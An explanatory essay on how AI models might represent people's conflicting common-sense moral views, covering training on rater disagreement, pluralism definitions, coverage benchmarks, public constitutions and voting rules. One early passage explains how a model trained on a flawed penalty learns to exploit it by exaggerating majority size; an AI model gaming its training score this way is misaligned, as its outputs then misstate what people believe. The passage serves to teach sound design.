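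Developers can also deliberately train models on human ratings. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify whether texts were sarcastic, positive or offensive, and to give a confidence level for each answer. The training rewarded confidence that matched the split among raters. For example, if 60 percent of raters found a remark offensive, the model's confidence that it was offensive should be 60 percent. Lu and colleagues report that this made the models less overconfident on borderline texts without making them worse at predicting the majority's label, and that the benefit extended to data unlike the training examples.

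This is a promising way to counter the narrow range of answers that post-training tends to produce, but each text had only three to six raters, so the splits were rough estimates. Even if a population is evenly divided, five randomly chosen raters will split four to one or five to zero three times in eight.

A model trained on a score will also learn to exploit any flaw in it. Suppose a developer compares a model's probability with one person's vote at a time, on a claim that 57 percent of people accept. If the penalty is the distance between the probability and the vote (1 for yes, 0 for no), an accurate answer of 0.57 has an average penalty of 0.49 and an answer of 1 averages only 0.43, so the model would learn to exaggerate the size of the majority. If the penalty is the squared distance, the averages are 0.25 and 0.43, and the accurate answer is best. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem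 by comparing the model's confidence with the overall split of votes.

A better formula can't correct a poor choice of target. A model trained to agree with the majority would learn to state popular errors as fact, whereas one trained to predict the majority's answer would only have to report what most people say. A model trained on a mixed sample of groups A and B would learn to give A's answer whenever A had enough raters to decide the result. Each such answer would raise the model's score while moving it further from what people in group B believe, and only separate scores for the two groups would show this.

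## What should an AI system do when people's common sense conflicts?

A benchmark can report separate scores for groups A and B, but an assistant has to give each user a reply. Surveys can measure what each group believes, but they can't determine what the assistant should do about it. As Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, people could be mistaken, and what they do or believe doesn't settle what anyone ought to do.

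A developer who trains a model to imitate people still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel or fanatical. *Measuring the Machine* argues that evaluators should describe the values a model expresses and not declare what they ought to be. This is a sensible rule for evaluators, but it doesn't help developers, because their model will still either give an answer or refuse, and a refusal also has consequences for the user.

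### The case for deferring to common sense

A system defers to common sense if it acts on what most people in a community would accept, even where its developer disagrees. One argument for deferring is that it is more legitimate, since the system would otherwise probably reflect the values of a small number of people at a technology company. Gabriel notes that majority voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. But a survey is a poor substitute for a vote. The people who rated claims for Whiting and Watts weren't deciding how chatbots should behave, and might have answered differently if they had been.

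Deference also makes a system predictable, because people could rely on it to share their expectations, as they rely on one another. Gabriel adds that moral beliefs help communities cooperate, and that a system that followed them would be harder to use for malicious ends. A system that acted on an unusual moral theory might be right more often but harder for people to predict and cooperate with.

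The moral theories themselves are another reason for caution. According to Gabriel, each of the main Western theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some situations or leaves too much undecided. For example, a simple form of utilitarianism implies that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient if the organs would save five others. Nearly everyone rejects this, and many philosophers already use common sense as a check by counting that rejection as evidence against the theory.

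In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick examined whether everyday moral rules, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, were clear, self-evident on reflection, consistent with one another and generally accepted. He found that they work well until someone asks about exceptions. For example, people who agree that promises should be kept may disagree, or have no answer, about whether a promise still binds you if the person you made it to has died, or if keeping it would now do harm. Sidgwick concluded that common sense needs a further principle to settle such cases, and argued that this principle was utilitarian. His result is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to defer to common sense, because common sense gives the least guidance in the cases where people need it.

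### The case against

Majorities can be badly wrong, as Delphi's critics pointed out about slavery. Gabriel thinks we may be making errors of the same kind now, and that tying AI too closely to present-day morality would be a mistake. One reply is that developers live in the present too, so a system that overrules the public will usually follow somebody else's present-day opinion. Another is that reformers have often argued from beliefs their opponents already held, such as that cruelty is wrong, so common sense contains some of what is needed to correct it. But neither reply deals with the danger that a system repeating a prejudice to millions of users might make it harder for opinion to change. Developers could reduce this risk by collecting people's views again every few years.

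Deferring to the majority can also leave minorities permanently outvoted. In the last section's example, a mixed sample accepted a claim that nine in ten members of group B rejected. A developer could respond by setting limits that no majority can override, such as basic rights, or by requiring agreement within every group. Both options are reasonable, but they mean the system no longer simply defers to the majority.

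People also answer surveys quickly, and Gabriel notes that their ethical beliefs vary with how a researcher describes a choice. Giving them time, information and a chance to argue would probably improve their answers. But views they reach through discussion are no longer ones they take for granted, so a developer who prefers those views has judged common sense to be inadequate.

The hardest objection to telling an AI system to defer to common sense is that communities differ in what they consider common sense, so the instruction doesn't help until someone specifies whose to follow. Gabriel cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who uses the phrase "the tragedy of common sense morality" for conflicts that arise because decent people hold different common-sense views about what is right.

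### Three readings of one survey

Suppose a survey finds that 70 percent of people in one country, but 40 percent in another, think adult children should look after their elderly parents.

A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. For a realist, the percentages are at most evidence, and their value depends on how well informed and impartial the respondents were. If the two majorities disagree about the same duty, one of them is wrong. But they may not be disagreeing about the same duty. If only the second country has good public care for old people, its citizens may accept that somebody must look after parents but think that the state does it.

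A relativist believes that right and wrong depend on a community's standards, so both majorities may be right about their own country. On this view, the survey nearly settles the moral question. But it leaves open which standards apply to a woman from the first country who lives in the second, and why the dissenting 30 percent should count as mistaken. Gabriel objects that a naive relativism would permit oppressive practices wherever they had enough local support.

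Gabriel himself looks for a fair procedure. He thinks that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everybody else of it by evidence and reason, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. If the technology were powerful, this could become a form of domination. He therefore seeks principles that people with different beliefs could all accept. Someone who takes this approach would ask who took part in the survey and whether the losing side could accept the result. They might well conclude that an assistant should leave the decision to the family.

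Gabriel suggests three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights, his main example, which people may support on religious, contractual or practical grounds. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but don't apply to most choices, while rights to goods such as health care apply to more choices but have less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the reviewers found that the documents differed on what these principles required, and companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation had.

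Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which they don't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The last way is to let people discuss and vote on the principles.

These methods can rule out some behaviour, but they leave most everyday questions open, such as whether an elderly mother should move in with her son. They aren't completely neutral either. Gabriel starts from the idea that people are free and equal, and someone who thinks the oldest family member should decide for the rest may not accept that.

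### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could fairly represent people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

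A minor norm is enough to show how they differ. Suppose someone takes twelve items to a supermarket checkout for ten items or fewer. In an invented survey, 60 percent of customers say this is always wrong, 30 percent say it is fine if nobody is waiting, and 10 percent say it is always fine.

| | A customer asks an assistant for advice | Software controls the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the range | It explains all three views | It can't both accept and reject the basket |
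| Adapting to a person or group | It answers according to the customer's own values | It has to choose between this customer and the people waiting behind |
| Matching the population | It says "always wrong" in 60 percent of chats | With people waiting, it accepts one such basket in ten, at random |

Presenting the range of answers works well for advice, as long as somebody can say which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. By this definition, an error that nearly everyone shares counts as correct. They also warn of false balance, where a model makes a fringe view look as respectable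 as a well-supported one. One remedy they suggest is to state how much support each answer has, though they note that models do this poorly. In the checkout example, the assistant could say that most customers would object, but that many wouldn't mind if nobody was waiting.

Adapting to the user suits people who want help thinking through their own values. But someone has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. It is also unclear when a model should adapt. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should change its answer to a question about values just because the user has mentioned a country. When the prompt named a country, Qwen3-235B's answers changed noticeably but ended up slightly further, on average, from opinion in that country. Adapting can also narrow the range of views a user sees. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism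 through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer of the views in a crowd's responses after a user revealed a belief.

A model that matches the spread of opinion in a population is useful for simulating a survey, but it would give strange advice, because a customer who asked twice could get opposite answers. It would also voice harmful opinions as often as the population does. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask who the target population would be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. They don't recommend this form of pluralism where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three of their definitions of pluralism.

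Post-training may replace one kind of pluralism with another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examined answers to open-ended questions and found that post-trained models give longer replies, each combining information that a base model would spread over several. It concludes that this, along with the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful text, largely explains the apparent loss of variety. This change is an improvement for an adviser, but it can't explain the narrow answers that models give to multiple-choice surveys, where a reply has no room for several views.

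None of the three is much use to the software at the checkout. The obvious solution is for the shop to set a rule and display it, because the shop is entitled to decide and customers can complain to the manager. When a system has to act, who has the authority to choose and whether the people affected can challenge the choice matter more than how well the system represents opinion.

### How many viewpoints do models represent?

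*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well eight models present the range of opinion. The study used 15 political questions and 45 about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age and whether it is wrong to leave a dog outside all the time. The participants were 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions in their own words, voted on other people's answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's reply represented their view.

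The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4, meaning "mostly represented":

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, so its coverage was 0.33. About 61 percent of participants held the first, that gun laws should be stricter, and about 5 percent held the second, a mixed position. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the share of participants who held it, the score rose to 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints.

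Across all 60 questions, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.42 after adjustment for question difficulty. When viewpoints were weighted by size, the average was 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.53.

These scores are low, but 1.0 isn't a realistic target. About 60 people answered each question, and the researchers sometimes divided them into many groups, such as 19 on whether to fire government workers, so some groups must have been tiny. The groups also overlapped, since people approved of about half of the statements they saw from other groups. The rating may not measure quite the right thing. A reply that covers both sides of the gun debate fairly could leave each side feeling only partly represented, which might be why seven models scored zero.

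People in another study tended to judge the models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted (coverage and neutrality correlated at −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a possible trade-off, because a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most views. The argument is plausible, but the correlation is based on seven models and could easily be due to chance.

To test newer models without recruiting more people, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the 11 models. The predictions are too rough to rank the models precisely. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, while people's own ratings gave it 0.23, and the eight original models' scores from human ratings ranged only from 0.22 to 0.36. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found a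 related weakness in leading models, which tended to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contained.

Coverage alone would also reward a model for listing every opinion it could think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with validity:

validity = listed viewpoints that people hold / all viewpoints listed

If people hold four views on a question and a model lists six, including three of those four, its coverage is 75 percent and its validity is 50 percent. Someone still has to choose the views in the reference set, and the same paper points out that the result depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible.

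### Asking the public for rules

Developers can also ask people directly how a model should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but had to have some familiarity with generative AI. They used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275 statements.

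The voting data split the participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. To protect the smaller one, the researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose that 90 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 72 percent of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.36. A statement that 86 percent of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The lowest score of any statement in the constitution was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

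This is a good way to avoid imposing one group's view on another. It also removes most of the matters on which the groups conflict, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the cases that most need a rule. The score also depends on the number of groups. With five groups instead of two, 86 percent agreement in each would give a score of 0.47. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

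The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (MMLU), percent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
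| School mathematics (GSM8K), percent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Social bias | lower in all nine categories | higher in all nine categories |
| Closeness to American political opinion | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

Raters found the two models about equally helpful. They rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

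Training on principles chosen by members of the American public made the model's answers less like those of conservatives, moderates and liberals alike. Huang and colleagues think this is because those principles asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the people who chose them did not want a chatbot that mirrored their opinions, and a developer who matched its answers to opinion polls would be ignoring their request.

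The researchers also happened to test the supermarket case, using a complaint about a shopper with too many items in the quick checkout line. The model with the public constitution suggested giving people "the benefit of the doubt". The other replied that it wouldn't be constructive to judge someone else's shopping. Neither reply addressed whether most people would consider the shopper rude.

The project had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. It also left the model to weigh conflicting principles, although the researchers say this needs much more human input. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers. It also points out that the chosen principles govern the model even when its user disagreed with them.

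OpenAI has tried something similar with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, who could all read English. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec.

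People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and the study measured agreement with the rules, not whether new rules changed a model's behaviour. Participants also judged each issue separately, so they could say they wanted a chatbot to write erotica, for example, without having to consider the safety of children. OpenAI gives this as a reason to deliberate further before making larger changes. The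 reason is fair, but it means that OpenAI still makes the final decisions, with the public only advising.

Both projects looked for agreement, whereas the Community Alignment dataset, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, was designed to record disagreement. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, the researchers found that people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models did. Ratings can't reveal such differences when the replies take nearly the same position, as they usually did in the data that Bhatia and colleagues examined. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different replies, and showed that training methods learned more about people's differing preferences from them. They then collected almost 200,000 comparisons of such replies. The dataset gives developers better information about who disagrees with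 whom, but developers still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

### Choosing a rule for combining views

Developers who train a model on many people's ratings are already combining those people's preferences. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose deliberately how to combine these preferences, using social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. They also want developers to justify whom they ask and what kind of feedback they collect.

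One property they discuss is that adding near-copies of an option shouldn't change the result. Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer the reply "That's rude" and 40 percent prefer "That's fine". If someone adds "That's bad manners", the 60 percent may split evenly, and "That's fine" will win with 40 percent of the votes. Models often produce near-copies, so a developer who counted only first choices could easily get the wrong winner. Some other voting rules avoid this.

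The choice of rule also determines how much a minority's objection counts. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules with a setting, α, that controls how strongly the result favours the people who are worst off. If u₁ to uₙ are the ratings that n people give to a reply, then:

score = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

When α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. When α = 1, the formula is undefined, so the rule uses the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating. In an invented example, three people rate two replies out of 10.

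| | Ratings | α = 0 | α = 1 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Reply Y | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5 |

Averaging selects X, which two people love and one hates, while the other two settings select Y, which nobody minds much. Survey data can't determine which setting is right, because that depends on how much weight a dissatisfied minority deserves. The calculation also assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's. If it doesn't, people who use extreme ratings will have too much influence on the average.

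Gabriel points to results in voting theory, starting with those of Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, which show that every rule for ranking options from individual preferences must violate some condition that seems reasonable. The last section described a similar result for linked claims. These theorems are a good reason to be open about which condition a rule violates, but not to avoid voting, because a developer who decides alone hasn't solved the problem either.

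### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which outsiders can read and criticise. According to *Collective alignment*, the Spec says that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI gives this as an example of a statement open to many interpretations. It fairly clearly covers a request for an essay arguing that children owe their parents nothing, but it is less clear what it implies for a user who asks, "Should my mother move in with us?"

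Meta has said it wants its Llama models to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, however, Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly lower than the older Llama 3.3 (0.38 against 0.40), though the difference could be due to chance. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance, and that Claude should state clear facts plainly even if some people dislike them.

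The three companies' approaches resemble Overton pluralism, which suits questions such as abortion, where many users would resent a chatbot that took sides, but suits everyday norms less well. Someone who asks whether it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning wants an answer and would find a balanced survey of opinion tiresome. A useful reply would be that most people in the user's country would probably mind, but a neighbour who works nights might not. Giving that reply requires estimating opinion, which models do better than simulating it.

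Rules about balanced replies don't help much when an assistant acts for people who disagree. Suppose two flatmates share an assistant that controls the heating, and one thinks it obvious that a bedroom should be cold at night while the other thinks it obvious that it should be warm. The assistant could learn from a national survey which view is more common, but holding the more common view doesn't entitle either flatmate to set the temperature. The assistant should ask them both. If it can't, it should follow whatever they last agreed on, or choose a setting that either can easily change.
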